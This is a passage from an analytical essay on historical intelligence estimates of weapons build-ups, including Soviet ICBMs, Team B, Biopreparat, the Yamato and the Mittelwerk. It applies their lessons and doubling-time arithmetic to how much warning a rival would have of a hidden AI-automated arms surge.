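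|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 250 | 0.35 |
| June 1961 | 275–300 | 0.39–0.42 |
| September 1961 | 350–450 | 0.49–0.63 |
| July 1962 | 550–650 | 0.78–0.92 |
| March 1963 | 700–750 | 0.99–1.06 |

The last forecast was excellent, but by then the Soviet Union had completed about 600 launchers and was building 75 more, so analysts could see 95 per cent of the final force. Each earlier forecast had assumed that construction would soon stop, and analysts raised the figure when it did not.

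Garthoff blames this on American ideas about which regions mattered. Estimators thought of Europe and Asia as the "periphery", and in 1963 they admitted they had difficulty understanding why Moscow gave so much priority to forces for use there. Soviet leaders, with American nuclear weapons based close to their borders, did not see these regions as peripheral.

From 1963, longer-range forecasts of the Soviet ICBM force were consistently too low. In October 1964, the month after CORONA satellites finished photographing every existing complex, estimators projected 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. In 1966 they projected 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976, and the force passed 1,200 about six years before then. Their counts of the current force and their forecasts for the next year or two were accurate throughout.

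The number of Soviet ICBM launchers was steady at 209 from 1963 to 1965, then grew more than sixfold by 1970, doubling roughly every two years. American analysts watched all of this growth with the best satellites in the world. They saw each new group of silos but kept expecting it to be one of the last.

The American estimators expected this because they thought the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and a few hundred in protected silos would do that. For several years they predicted that Moscow would not try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and had still decided on more than 1,000 ICBMs. The estimators made almost the opposite mistake to the British Air Staff, which had assumed in 1934 that Germany would build an air force in the British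 way. The Americans assumed that the Soviet Union would be satisfied with less than the United States had thought necessary for itself.

The armed services' interests do not explain these low forecasts. The air force usually gave the highest figures, but even its 1964 dissent projected only 600 to 900 ICBMs for 1970.

### The record of errors

The table below lists the main forecasts, using Garthoff's figures. "Team B" was a group of outside critics whom the CIA invited to write a competing estimate in 1976. The Backfire was a Soviet medium bomber.

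| Forecast made | What it predicted | What there was | Estimate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 850 tanker aircraft by 1959 | About 70 | 12 |
| 1954–57 | About 700 medium bombers by 1958 | Over 1,400 (1960) | Below 0.5 |
| 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | At most 150 | 4.7–5.3 |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBM launchers by mid-1961 | 4 | Up to 125 |
| February 1960 | 250 medium-range launchers from mid-1961 | 709 (1964) | 0.35 |
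| June 1961 | Up to 400 ICBM launchers by mid-1964 | 209 | Up to 1.9 |
| June 1961 (air force) | Up to 1,150 ICBM launchers by mid-1965 | 209 | Up to 5.5 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970 | 1,371 | 0.29–0.51 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 ICBM launchers by mid-1975 | 1,601 | 0.31–0.62 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 ICBM launchers by mid-1976 | 1,601 | 0.50–0.75 |
| 1976 (Team B) | 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | 235 | 2.1 |

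The ratio of 125 exaggerates the error in the 1957 forecast, because 500 was the top of the forecast range and the actual number, four, was very small. The forecasts of the 1960s had smaller ratios but were off by more launchers. The 1957 forecast was at most 496 launchers too high, while the 1964 forecast was at least 671 too low.

All the ICBM figures count launchers rather than missiles. Garthoff notes that the estimates left out missiles still on their way from the factory and any held in reserve, so they measured neither factory output nor the full stock. Counting launchers was good enough because an ICBM at that time was of little use without one, and each launcher was a large, fixed installation that took a long time to build. Drones don't need launchers like these, so a state could keep 100,000 of them in ordinary warehouses, and there would be nothing like a silo for a satellite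 to count.

The launcher forecasts improved in the 1970s largely because of two agreements made in 1972. One froze the number of ICBM launchers, and the other limited defences against missiles. In the late 1960s the estimates had raised the possibility of up to 7,000 Soviet launchers for defensive missiles. The second agreement, as amended by a 1974 protocol, allowed 100. No study of Soviet factories in 1968 could have predicted that limit, because the two governments had not yet agreed on it.

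### When plausible forecasts do not add up

After the treaty, the two sides competed on the quality of missiles and the number of warheads on each, and the forecasts became too high again. In every year from 1978 to 1985, the Soviet Union deployed fewer warheads than even the low end of the estimated range. From 1974 to 1986, the estimates consistently overstated how fast it would modernise its forces. Of 17 weapon systems that the CIA later reviewed, analysts had overestimated the initial deployment of ten and underestimated that of only one. In 1972, for example, they expected a new heavy bomber in 1978, but it arrived in 1988.

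In 1982, CIA analysts noticed part of the reason the forecasts were too high. The forecast for each weapon could seem reasonable, but the Soviet Union could not have afforded all of them together without a huge and unlikely increase in spending. Similarly, a state might have designs for ten factories, each of which it might well build, but money for only six. An analyst who considers each factory separately could easily forecast all ten, which would be two-thirds too many.

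The analysts could not correct the list because they could not tell which programmes Moscow would cut. By 1986 they had developed a method that ran thousands of random simulations to produce a more realistic total without identifying which weapons would be missing from it. The head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed explaining the problem in a footnote to that year's estimate, but the footnote was rejected and the overestimates continued.

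Anyone forecasting an AI-run surge would face the same difficulty. Satellite images might show land cleared for many plants, each of which might be feasible alone, but the plants would compete for the same machine tools, chips and electricity. A forecast of the total therefore has to start from those shared inputs.

### Pricing an arsenal item by item

The CIA could check totals like these against its estimates of what the Soviet armed forces cost. American officials did not believe the defence budget that Moscow published, so CIA analysts built their own. In outline, they listed what the Soviet forces had and did in a year, including new weapons, construction, maintenance and the number of people in uniform. They then estimated the cost of each item and added up the results.

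Analysts used two sets of prices. The dollar estimate was what it would have cost the United States to reproduce the Soviet programmes. The rouble estimate was meant to show what the programmes cost the Soviet economy, and for much of it analysts needed ratios between rouble and dollar prices. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, describes the enormous research that went into price ratios for the economy as a whole. The CIA consulted American firms, and it also bought Soviet goods and had American manufacturers of similar products appraise them.

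The choice of prices affects the comparison. If analysts value Soviet conscripts at American military wages, for instance, a large and badly paid army looks very expensive. The CIA estimated that Soviet defence activity from 1973 to 1987 was 21 per cent larger than American activity in dollars but only 7 per cent larger in roubles. American officials mostly quoted the dollar figure.

The method could work well as a check on forecasts. In one case the CIA's economists objected that an estimate of Soviet-bloc air defences included an unrealistic number of fighters and missiles. To make them all, the bloc would have had to slow the growth of its heavy industry and expand its electronics industry far more than anyone expected.

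The method's weak point was prices. In May 1976 the CIA announced that it had been greatly underestimating what Soviet defence cost.

| | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence spending, 1970 | 29 billion roubles | 40–50 billion |
| Defence spending, 1975 | 34 billion roubles | 55–60 billion |
| Yearly growth | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of national output | Under 8% | 11–13% |

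About 90 per cent of the increase in the CIA's estimate of Soviet military spending came from better information about prices and costs, although many people took it to mean that the CIA had discovered a much larger Soviet military. The estimate for 1975 rose by 21 to 26 billion roubles, so newly found activity can have accounted for only 2 or 3 billion, less than a tenth of the old total. The Soviet Union had about as many tanks and missiles as the CIA had thought, but each had cost more to make.

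The news therefore suggested that the Soviet leadership was willing to give up more for defence than analysts had thought, which was worrying, but also that its arms industry was much less efficient, so the build-up might be harder to sustain. In Congress and the administration, the main effect was to damage confidence in the CIA's figures.

The next large error was missing a slowdown in Soviet military spending. Soviet purchases of weapons stopped growing around 1975 or 1976 and stayed roughly flat for about nine years, while total defence spending grew by about 2 per cent a year. The CIA continued to report growth of 4 to 5 per cent. In April 1981 a study that drew on more than 40 research projects concluded that military spending would have to keep rising through the 1980s to pay for all the programmes under way. Analysts noticed the plateau only when they re-examined their estimates in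 1982, and the agency announced it in 1983. According to Noren, senior officials at the CIA and the Defense Department strongly resisted the finding because it came during President Reagan's military build-up.

If an analyst assumed 4.5 per cent growth for six years when the true rate was 2 per cent, the final total would be only about 16 per cent too high, a respectable estimate ratio of 1.16. But whether a military build-up is accelerating or has levelled off matters a great deal to policy. American intelligence took about seven years to report that the Soviet build-up had levelled off, even though the weapons themselves were among the most closely watched objects in the world.

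### Team B and its critics

By the mid-1970s, the low forecasts of the previous decade had made some people suspect that the CIA was complacent. Several members of the president's intelligence advisory board proposed letting a group of outsiders with more sceptical views see the same secret evidence and write a competing estimate. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, rejected the idea, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976. The historian Richard Pipes led the group, which became known as Team B.

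Team B argued that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war and might achieve a useful degree of superiority within ten years. Garthoff concludes that virtually all its criticisms of the official estimates were wrong. Team B expected more than twice as many Backfire bombers as the Soviet Union had in 1984, and it predicted a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It also criticised the official estimates for suggesting that economic problems might limit the Soviet build-up, just as Soviet weapons purchases were levelling off.

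American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and Team B thought this was ominous. Sometimes that is a fair inference, because a secret programme may leave no trace. But if analysts treat both evidence and its absence as signs of danger, nothing the other side does can reassure them. The weight they give to a lack of evidence should depend on how likely they would have been to see the programme if it existed.

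Team B still has defenders, including Steven Rosen of Harvard. In a comment on Garthoff's review, he agreed that some of Team B's projections were wrong but thought it had forced analysts to take seriously that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons differently. He thought those leaders believed that more was better and that superiority was worth a lot of money. This is a good point about the 1960s, when the CIA's forecasts failed because analysts assumed that Moscow would be content with a modest force, but it is a much less persuasive defence of Team B's own numbers.

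The official estimates for the late 1970s included more accurate Soviet missiles, as Team B had claimed, but Garthoff attributes this to new test results rather than to Team B's arguments. The revised figures were also too high, although this did not become clear until 1983. In the meantime they helped create the fear of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a Soviet first strike might destroy most American land-based missiles.

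### Did the estimates calm fears or feed them?

Noren, who worked on the CIA's estimates of Soviet defence costs, wrote a history of them with his colleague Noel Firth. They concluded that without the estimates, Soviet military programmes would have looked more alarming and the United States would have spent much more on defence. The main evidence is that rival calculations at the time put growth in Soviet defence spending at more than 10 per cent a year. If the government had believed those, it might well have tried to keep up.

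Some evidence points the other way, including some in Noren's own account. In 1975 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, used a comparison of Soviet and American spending to warn that the United States would be in serious trouble if the trend continued. William Kaufmann, a Pentagon consultant for most of the 1970s, said he used the CIA figures to show why the defence budget should rise. When Soviet programmes began to cost less than American ones in the 1980s, officials lost interest in the comparison.

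Both accounts can be true. The estimates probably discredited the most extreme claims, and they also gave officials respectable figures with which to argue for higher spending. No one knows how much the United States would have spent without them.

A committee of outside economists that reviewed the CIA's work on the Soviet economy for Congress in the late 1980s found most of it accurate and timely, but thought the defence estimates relied on thin data and questionable methods. Charles Wolf, an economist at RAND, thought Soviet military spending was closer to 25 per cent of national output than to the CIA's estimate of 11 to 15 per cent. Garthoff also thinks the CIA's later estimate of 15 to 17 per cent was almost certainly too low.

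### What Soviet records can settle

Soviet archives have not settled how heavy a burden military spending was on the Soviet economy, and perhaps never will. Officials in Moscow set prices arbitrarily, so even Soviet leaders did not know what their forces really cost.

Evidence since the Cold War has been more useful on other points. In August 1950 the CIA credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs, but it had no stockpile of weapons ready for use that year, so the estimate was a false positive rather than an overestimate. On the largest question, Garthoff knows of no evidence that Soviet leaders ever thought they could win a nuclear war, though he adds that the debate cannot be fully resolved even now.

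Most of the "true" figures in the table of errors are later American counts, such as the 1,371 ICBM launchers in a 1970 estimate, not figures from Soviet archives. The table is therefore a good test of forecasts against what satellites later found, but it cannot show whether the satellites missed anything. The German records that Allied analysts captured in 1945 were a stricter test because they came from the side that had built the weapons.

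There are good reasons to trust the launcher counts. Silos are hard to move or disguise, satellites photographed them repeatedly, and both governments accepted arms treaties that relied on this kind of monitoring. Counts of anything small, mobile or kept indoors would be less trustworthy.

The table also includes only programmes that the United States was already watching. American intelligence had been tracking Soviet missiles since before the first ICBM flew. It knew roughly what a launch site should look like, and it could correct its forecasts when they proved wrong. The Soviet biological weapons industry has no row because nobody produced a yearly count of it that could be corrected in this way. A programme that analysts never suspected would enter the record only if someone found out about it later.

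## Civilian cover, dispersal and underground plants

The United States failed to count much of the Soviet biological weapons industry, largely because most of the plants passed for civilian laboratories. Other states have put weapons work behind screens, inside a mountain or in hundreds of small workshops. None of these methods hid everything, and some greatly reduced output.

### Why some production is easier to hide

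In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe rated 24 weapon technologies on two scales to explain why states can limit some of them by treaty but not others. The first, *distinguishability*, is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the object looks like, whether the military and civilian versions share production steps, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable pattern, and how fast an owner can convert it. The second, *integration*, is how many uses the technology has in the armed forces and the civilian economy. The more uses it has, the more unrelated secrets an inspector would learn.

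A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles but wanted inspectors on the ground, because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s only the missiles were kept in silos, so the two governments could agree on limits without on-site inspections. Nuclear power is still hard to tell from weapons work, but nuclear technology has few uses, and most states have accepted inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe find almost no agreements on technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They put drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology in this "dead zone".

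Vaynman and Volpe's theory is about treaties, but its two scales, distinguishability and integration, also matter to a rival that uses satellites and spies and doesn't need the owner's consent. A widely used technology offers many civilian sites in which to hide weapons work. Vaynman and Volpe left factories and manufacturing methods out of their data, but they remark that most of what they left out would have rated as indistinguishable and highly integrated.

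They did rate drones and conventional explosives. The table extends their criteria to the other products of an AI-run surge.

| Product | Telling military from civilian | Place in the economy |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robots | Very hard: the same machine can pack parcels or assemble fuses | Would be everywhere in an automated economy |
| Small drones | Hard: farmers, film crews and armies use similar frames and motors | Widely used by both |
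| Long-range attack drones | Easier once complete: few civilians need an aircraft that flies one way | Narrow use, though many parts are ordinary |
| Shells and warheads | Easy once made | Narrow use, but mines and farms buy most of the ingredients |

A rival could therefore judge the purpose of a build-up most easily from its munitions and least easily from its robots, which make fast growth possible.

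### Civilian cover: Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its work on them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes nearly 50 institutes and production plants that worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical complex called Biopreparat. The defence ministry had five more sites. Biopreparat's secret laboratories employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001), an obituary of the man who exposed them.

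Western governments had a strong clue about Soviet biological weapons work ten years before they had a witness. In 1979, anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military biological site. The CIA blamed weapons research (The Spectator, 1993), while Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat (National Security Archive). The CIA was right, but an accident at one military site revealed little about dozens of civilian institutes elsewhere.

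In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of those institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris while visiting France. Another senior scientist defected in 1992. The West learned how large the programme was only after these defections. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later put the programme's stockpile at hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox.

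Even the defectors could not explain everything, because Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know why the leadership had ordered the programme or how the military meant to use the weapons. The West may also have known more before 1989 than it appears. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which introduces a book on the subject, reports that the historians learned far more from interviews than from declassified records, and that an unknown number of American reports are still secret.

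The same historians describe an American deception that probably backfired. In the late 1960s the United States spread false hints that it had a clandestine biological weapons programme. The historians call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, and given Moscow another reason to continue its own programme.

Civilian cover probably took little extra effort, since a weapons laboratory needs much of the same equipment and training as a vaccine laboratory. But the case is better evidence that a state can hide what its plants are for than that it can hide a huge volume of goods. Alabuga would produce about 1,300 tonnes of drones a month at the capacity reported in October 2026, assuming each drone weighs about 200 kg. That is more than the whole anthrax stockpile Alibek describes.

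### Screens and false labels: the Yamato

Japan began building the battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi* in the late 1930s. It banned photography, put a roof over part of one building slip and hung a huge rope curtain to block the view. At Nagasaki it added a 400-ton camouflage net, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020).

The screens did not hide the ships' existence. In January 1938 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan was building two battleships of well over 35,000 tons and planning a third and possibly a fourth. Japan was more successful at hiding the size of the ships and their guns. Each ship had nine 18.1-inch guns and displaced about 64,000 tons. The estimates below come from a chronology by NavWeaps, a naval reference site.

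| Date | Whose estimate | Tons | Guns | Estimate ratio (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1938 | British, French and German attachés | 45,000 | Twelve 16-inch | 0.70 |
| October 1942 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 35,000 | Nine 16-inch | 0.55 |
| Spring 1943 | US Pacific Fleet intelligence | Not given | Nine 17.7-inch | – |
| February 1944 | American photo interpreters and ship designers | At least 60,000 | Nine 18-inch | At least 0.94 |
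| August 1944 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 40,000 | Smaller than 18-inch | 0.63 |

Weapons and Warfare gives the naval intelligence office's early figure as 45,000 tons rather than 35,000, but that was still far too low. The 12 per cent error in gun size meant a larger error in shell weight, which rises with roughly the cube of the shell's width. A 16-inch shell would weigh about 30 per cent less than an 18.1-inch shell of the same shape.

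A false label did much to hide the guns' size. Japan officially called them 40 cm (15.7 inch) guns, according to NavWeaps. In October 1943 the Americans intercepted a message about "special type 40 cm" ammunition, which strengthened their belief that the guns were 16-inch. Germany also gave the V-1 flying bomb a misleading official name, which meant "anti-aircraft target apparatus".

The Americans caused the last part of the error themselves. In February 1944 a reconnaissance aircraft photographed one of the ships at Truk, a Japanese base in the Pacific. The photo interpreters judged correctly that it had 18-inch guns. The designers worked out that such a ship must displace at least 60,000 tons, but then argued that so large a ship would be impractical. In June a prisoner who had been an admiral's clerk explained the "special type" label by repeating the jokes Japanese sailors made about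 it. Yet in late August the intelligence office was still discounting the larger guns in its weekly bulletin. Analysts with photographs of a robot factory growing at an unheard-of rate could just as easily discount what they showed.

Japan spent little on screening two ships from view compared with what it spent building them. A factory already has a roof, which hides the work inside at no extra cost.

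### Burial: the Mittelwerk

Germany tried dispersing V-2 rocket production before moving it underground. In April 1943 officials planned to build 900 rockets a month at three sites, partly to make production less vulnerable to bombing. By late August bombers had hit all three. One raid was aimed at nearby aircraft factories, according to After the Battle's *Nordhausen* (1998), a detailed history of the underground plant that replaced the three sites.

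In July an official had heard about a fuel depot inside the Kohnstein, a mountain in central Germany. A state-controlled company had been tunnelling there since 1936, and its miners removed nearly a million cubic metres of rock in the first two phases. Quarrymen had worked the mountain for decades and a chemical works wanted the stone, so the digging had an innocent explanation. The depot became the Mittelwerk, the largest underground factory in the world. Camouflage covered at least one entrance.

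Germany could move production underground within months only because it had already spent seven years excavating the site for another purpose. An industrial sector that doubled every year would grow 128-fold in seven years, so a state that had to dig first would miss most of the growth it wanted to hide. Robot crews would dig faster, but they would still have to dispose of the excavated rock.

The plant never came near the highest target, an official's demand in July 1943 for 2,000 V-2s a month from all sites. The Mittelwerk completed 4,575 between August 1944 and March 1945, or about 570 a month, according to Subterranea Britannica's *Nordhausen V2 Factory and Dora Concentration Camp*. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* describes the later underground projects as often "grotesquely unrealistic".

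Some 60,000 forced labourers worked on the V-weapons and 20,000 of them died, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Slave Labor Built V-Weapons*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Wonder Weapons and Slave Labor* (2020) reports that building the V-2 and fitting out its factory killed more than twice as many prisoners as the rocket killed Allied soldiers and civilians.

The Allies knew about Germany's rocket programme long before they saw the factory that built the rockets. In November 1939 the British learned from an anonymous letter that Germany was experimenting with rockets and had an important research station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, in the British official history, almost nothing more reached London for three years because the intelligence services had more urgent problems. Photographs, intercepted signals and Polish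 agents then confirmed the programme, and British bombers struck Peenemünde in August 1943.

That raid helped drive production underground, where photographs were of little use. In early August 1944 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee could say only that "about a thousand of these rockets" might exist (Hunt, in *Lost In Space*). According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the Allies made their first concerted attacks on V-weapon plants inside Germany that July and August. They had learned something about the Mittelwerk by April 1945, because officers told the American troops approaching Nordhausen to "expect something a little unusual". The soldiers found the Dora concentration camp, with well over a thousand corpses, and then tunnels full of rocket parts.

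Building the plant underground also didn't hide the markings on the rockets, so the London analysts could still estimate output from serial numbers. The Mittelwerk also needed parts from ordinary factories all over Germany. The American air commander Carl Spaatz saw a similar weakness in the V-1 programme and proposed bombing the plants that made its gyro compasses.

### Dispersal: Ukraine's workshops

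A state that buries one large plant risks losing the whole secret at once. If it splits production among many small sites, a rival will almost certainly find some of them but may never find most. Suppose there are 500 workshops, and a rival has a 1 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds none is less than 1 per cent, but on average it finds only five. From those five, the rival learns that the build-up exists but very little about where the other workshops are. But real workshops share suppliers, couriers and paymasters, so one stolen delivery list could expose dozens.

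Ukraine makes many of its drones this way and does not try to hide that it makes them. If workshops averaged 1,000 drones a month, the 10 million a year that Zelensky reported in mid-2026 would take more than 800 workshops.

Nobody has published a count of the workshops Russia has found, but the output figures allow a rough inference. Russia used more than 8,700 drones against Ukraine in October. Even if nine out of ten had failed to get through, the rest could have hit each of 800 workshops once. But Ukrainian deliveries grew strongly, so Russia probably did not know where most of the workshops were, or they moved and recovered faster than it could strike them. The ceiling that industry officials described in November could have many causes, and is not in itself evidence that Russia had got better at finding workshops.

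Small drones are unusually well suited to dispersed production because a few people can assemble them on benches from purchased parts. Aircraft engine production is harder to disperse. When American bombing forced Japan to scatter its engine plants late in the Second World War, the tunnels, roads, rail spurs and power connections were not ready. Shortages of special steels had already started to reduce output, and the decline then became "precipitous", according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey. Japan had put off dispersal, according to the survey, because the armed forces needed aircraft at once. A state building up its forces rapidly would face the same pressure to delay.

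Automation could make small workshops more efficient, since AI could coordinate hundreds of them and check quality at each. It would do little for steelworks, power stations or chip plants, which become far more expensive when split up. A state might therefore disperse the final assembly of drones quite cheaply, but the industries it needs to build more factories would remain large and easy to see.

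### Fewer people to talk

Automated plants employ fewer people, so fewer people can defect, gossip or take a bribe. Biopreparat gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If it had 4,000 staff from the mid-1970s to 1989, its first senior defection to the West came after about 60,000 person-years. At the same rate, a network with 400 staff would go an average of 150 years before its first.

One case cannot establish a rate, and this one came from a country that made it very hard to leave. A larger problem is that the calculation treats every employee as equally dangerous to the secret. Pasechnik ran an institute, and Penkovsky, who reported that Khrushchev's missile force was a bluff, was a well-connected colonel. Robots would replace assembly workers who each know only one step, but the state would still need directors, engineers and officials who know what the whole plant is for.

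But AI would also take over office work, and the prisoner who gave away the secret of the *Yamato*'s guns had been a clerk. A government that automated its clerical work as well as its assembly lines would have fewer well-informed witnesses. Until robots could also build the plants, though, each new site would still bring in surveyors, electricians and lorry drivers.

A robot factory has to log its tasks, faults and stock levels to run, and those records could expose it. Someone who broke into its network could copy the production history of every machine, whereas a spy in a conventional factory might remember the output of one hall. Cutting the plant off from outside networks would make such copying much harder, but it would also make it harder to run many plants as one system. The argument that automation leaves fewer witnesses seems right about the number of human sources, but weaker about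 the total amount that could leak.

### Robots that change jobs

Converting a factory to weapons production used to require changing its machines. Even though the Heinkel He 111 was planned as both an airliner and a bomber, Germany still had to build the bombers. General-purpose robots could switch from making household appliances to making drones once their owner supplied new software and different parts. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, very fast conversion makes a technology's military and civilian uses much less distinguishable.

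Until the owner orders a civilian plant to switch to military production, there may be no secret to discover. Its managers can truthfully say it is civilian, and even the best-placed informant has nothing to report. A rival can only estimate what the plant could produce, and such estimates can be far off, as the French General Staff's figure for German aircraft in 1933 was.

Inspections would help less than one might expect, because even a state with nothing to hide might refuse them. In 1967 an American official observed that outsiders could often locate nuclear plants on their own, but that what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection". The same is true of robot factories. But while a nuclear inspector learns little about the rest of a country's economy or armed forces, an inspector in a robot factory would see trade secrets and learn which plants to bomb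 in a war. If a state refused entry, outsiders could not tell whether it was hiding a build-up or protecting these secrets.

Software cannot supply the moulds, jigs and components that a new product needs, though, or the new grippers that robots may need. A rival can make a more realistic estimate by looking for the scarcest military item. If a country's civilian plants could switch to making 100,000 drones a month, but its ammunition works could fill only 20,000 warheads a month, it could arm only 20,000 drones a month once any stockpile ran out. Allied analysts overlooked this kind of limit when they estimated V-1 output from its components.

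### What an automated plant still needs

An automated weapons plant needs data links, computing power and a steady supply of replacement motors and gearboxes. Tracking these can help a rival judge how large an automated sector is, but it gives little indication of whether the plants make weapons, because civilian plants need the same things. The computing could be in the robots themselves, or in a distant data centre that also serves banks and shops.

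Testing is more revealing, because it often happens outdoors. British experts had argued about the V-2 for over a year, and some estimated that its warhead weighed ten tons. In July 1944 the Home Secretary's ministry feared more than 100,000 deaths a month. By August the scientist R. V. Jones had established that the warhead weighed about one ton. According to Hunt, his evidence included photographs and the remains of two test rockets, one that came down in Sweden and one that the Polish resistance smuggled to Britain. Captured documents and prisoners confirmed the figure. A new long-range missile would still need test flights that radar can follow, but a small drone's trials could pass for those of a delivery company.

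Explosives are the clearest sign that a site is military. Robots would remove the danger to workers in an ammunition plant, but the plant would still need blast walls and widely spaced buildings to prevent a chain of explosions from destroying it, even if the drone factory did not need them.

The amount of new explosives capacity a build-up would need depends on the type of drone. Ten million small attack drones with 1.5 kg of explosive each would need 15,000 tonnes. Estonian intelligence thinks Russia made 3.4 million howitzer shells in 2025, which would have taken about 24,000 tonnes at roughly 7 kg a shell. A country with a large ammunition industry could therefore arm a huge fleet of small drones by making fewer shells, without building new plants. A million long-range drones with 50 kg warheads would need 50,000 tonnes, about twice as much as the shells, and the new plants to make and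 load that explosive would be hard to disguise.

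## How much warning a rival would have

*Warning time* is the time between when a rival recognizes a build-up and when the build-up becomes decisive. It depends mainly on *T*, the time the hidden capacity takes to double. After *t* years, capacity has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). If growth is steady and the rival's own capacity stays the same, three relations follow.

If capacity doubles every *T*, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) during a delay *d* between an observation and the decision based on it. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of *k* puts the timing off by T × log₂(k), because log₂(k) is the number of doublings needed to multiply something by *k*. A hidden sector that starts at a share *s* of the rival's capacity reaches parity after T × log₂(1/s).

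| | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth during a six-month delay | 1.4-fold | Fourfold |
| Timing error if the estimate is half the true figure | 1 year | 3 months |
| Time to parity from a 1% start | 6.6 years | 1.7 years |
| Time to parity from a 10% start | 3.3 years | 10 months |

Three months is shorter than any of the estimates for factories using ordinary machinery, so the right-hand column is a stress test rather than a forecast.

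A rival that underestimates the build-up by half loses one of the 6.6 doublings between 1 per cent and parity, whatever the doubling time. Faster growth means that the error takes away fewer months of warning, but it shortens the whole warning period in the same proportion. The American forecast of 250 Soviet medium-range launchers in 1960 was about a third of the eventual number, and an error of that size would have used up about one and a half doublings.

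The hidden sector's starting size doesn't affect how long the rival has once it recognises the build-up. If it does so when the hidden sector has reached 5 per cent of the rival's own capacity, the sector must double 4.3 more times to reach parity. That would take over four years at yearly doubling and 13 months at three-month doubling. If the rival needs six months to decide on a response and two years to build its first new plants, they would be ready before parity only if the hidden sector took longer than about seven months to double. Two years is a reasonable guess for today, since the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in slightly less, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

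Parity in production capacity is only a convenient marker. A state whose existing forces already match its rival's might gain a decisive edge well before then, while a rival with large stocks of weapons has longer to respond. Suppose the rival makes 100 missiles a year and has 1,000 in storage, while the hidden sector starts at one a year and doubles its output yearly. If both store everything they make, the hidden sector's output passes the rival's after 6.6 years, but its stock takes about 10.5 years to do so.

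### If the rival grows too

If the rival's capacity also grows, doubling every *R* years, the time to parity becomes log₂(1/s) ÷ (1/T − 1/R), so it depends on the difference between the two growth rates. Ordinary economic growth barely delays parity. If the sector doubles every year, a rival that doubles every 20 years delays parity from 6.6 years to 7.0. A rival that doubles every two years delays it to 13.3 years, and the sector never catches a rival that also doubles every year.

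More plausibly, the rival grows slowly until it notices the build-up, then copies it. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. The rival also has its old industry. Suppose it has 100 units of ordinary capacity and starts an automated sector of one unit, the same size as the hidden sector when it began.

| The rival starts | Hidden sector overtakes it after | The lead never exceeds |
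|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.6 years | No limit |
| 2 years late | 7.1 years | 4 to 1 |
| 6 months late | 8.4 years | 1.4 to 1 |

Copying hardly delays parity, but it limits how far behind the rival can fall. To cancel the head start completely, the rival has to begin with a bigger sector. If it is two years late, it needs four units, or 4 per cent of its existing capacity, which a determined government could probably convert or buy. If it is six years late, it needs 64 units, and no government could find that many machine tools at once. This assumes that the rival's AI and robots are as good as the other side's. If they aren't, early warning gives it time to negotiate, sabotage or attack, but not to catch up.

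### How long detection has taken

The table shows how long outsiders took to notice earlier build-ups, and how long they took to get the size roughly right.

| Case | Start of work | First detection | Size roughly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| German air force | January 1933 | 5 months or less | 22 months |
| *Yamato* and *Musashi* | November 1937 | 2 months | Over 6 years |
| First Soviet ICBMs | August 1957 (first test) | At once | About 4 years |
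| Soviet ICBM expansion | About 1965 | Probably under a year | Probably under a year |
| Soviet biological weapons | After 1972 | Up to 7 years | Up to 17–20 years |
| Yumen silo field | March–October 2020 | 8–15 months | The same for silos; unknown for missiles |
| Alabuga drone factory | April 2023 | 7 months or less | 17–20 months |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. For example, Germany's is 1933, when large-scale production began, but the country had been preserving skills and designs since 1919. The Yumen and Alabuga intervals end when the public found out, and governments may have known sooner. The table also has the opposite bias, towards short intervals, because it can include only programmes that somebody eventually found.

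Outsiders noticed within 15 months in every case except biological weapons. A sector that doubled yearly would have grown at most 2.4-fold by then, which leaves considerable warning if it started small. Estimating the size correctly usually took at least 17 months, long enough for the same sector to grow 2.7-fold. For the first Soviet ICBMs it took four years, which would allow 16-fold growth.

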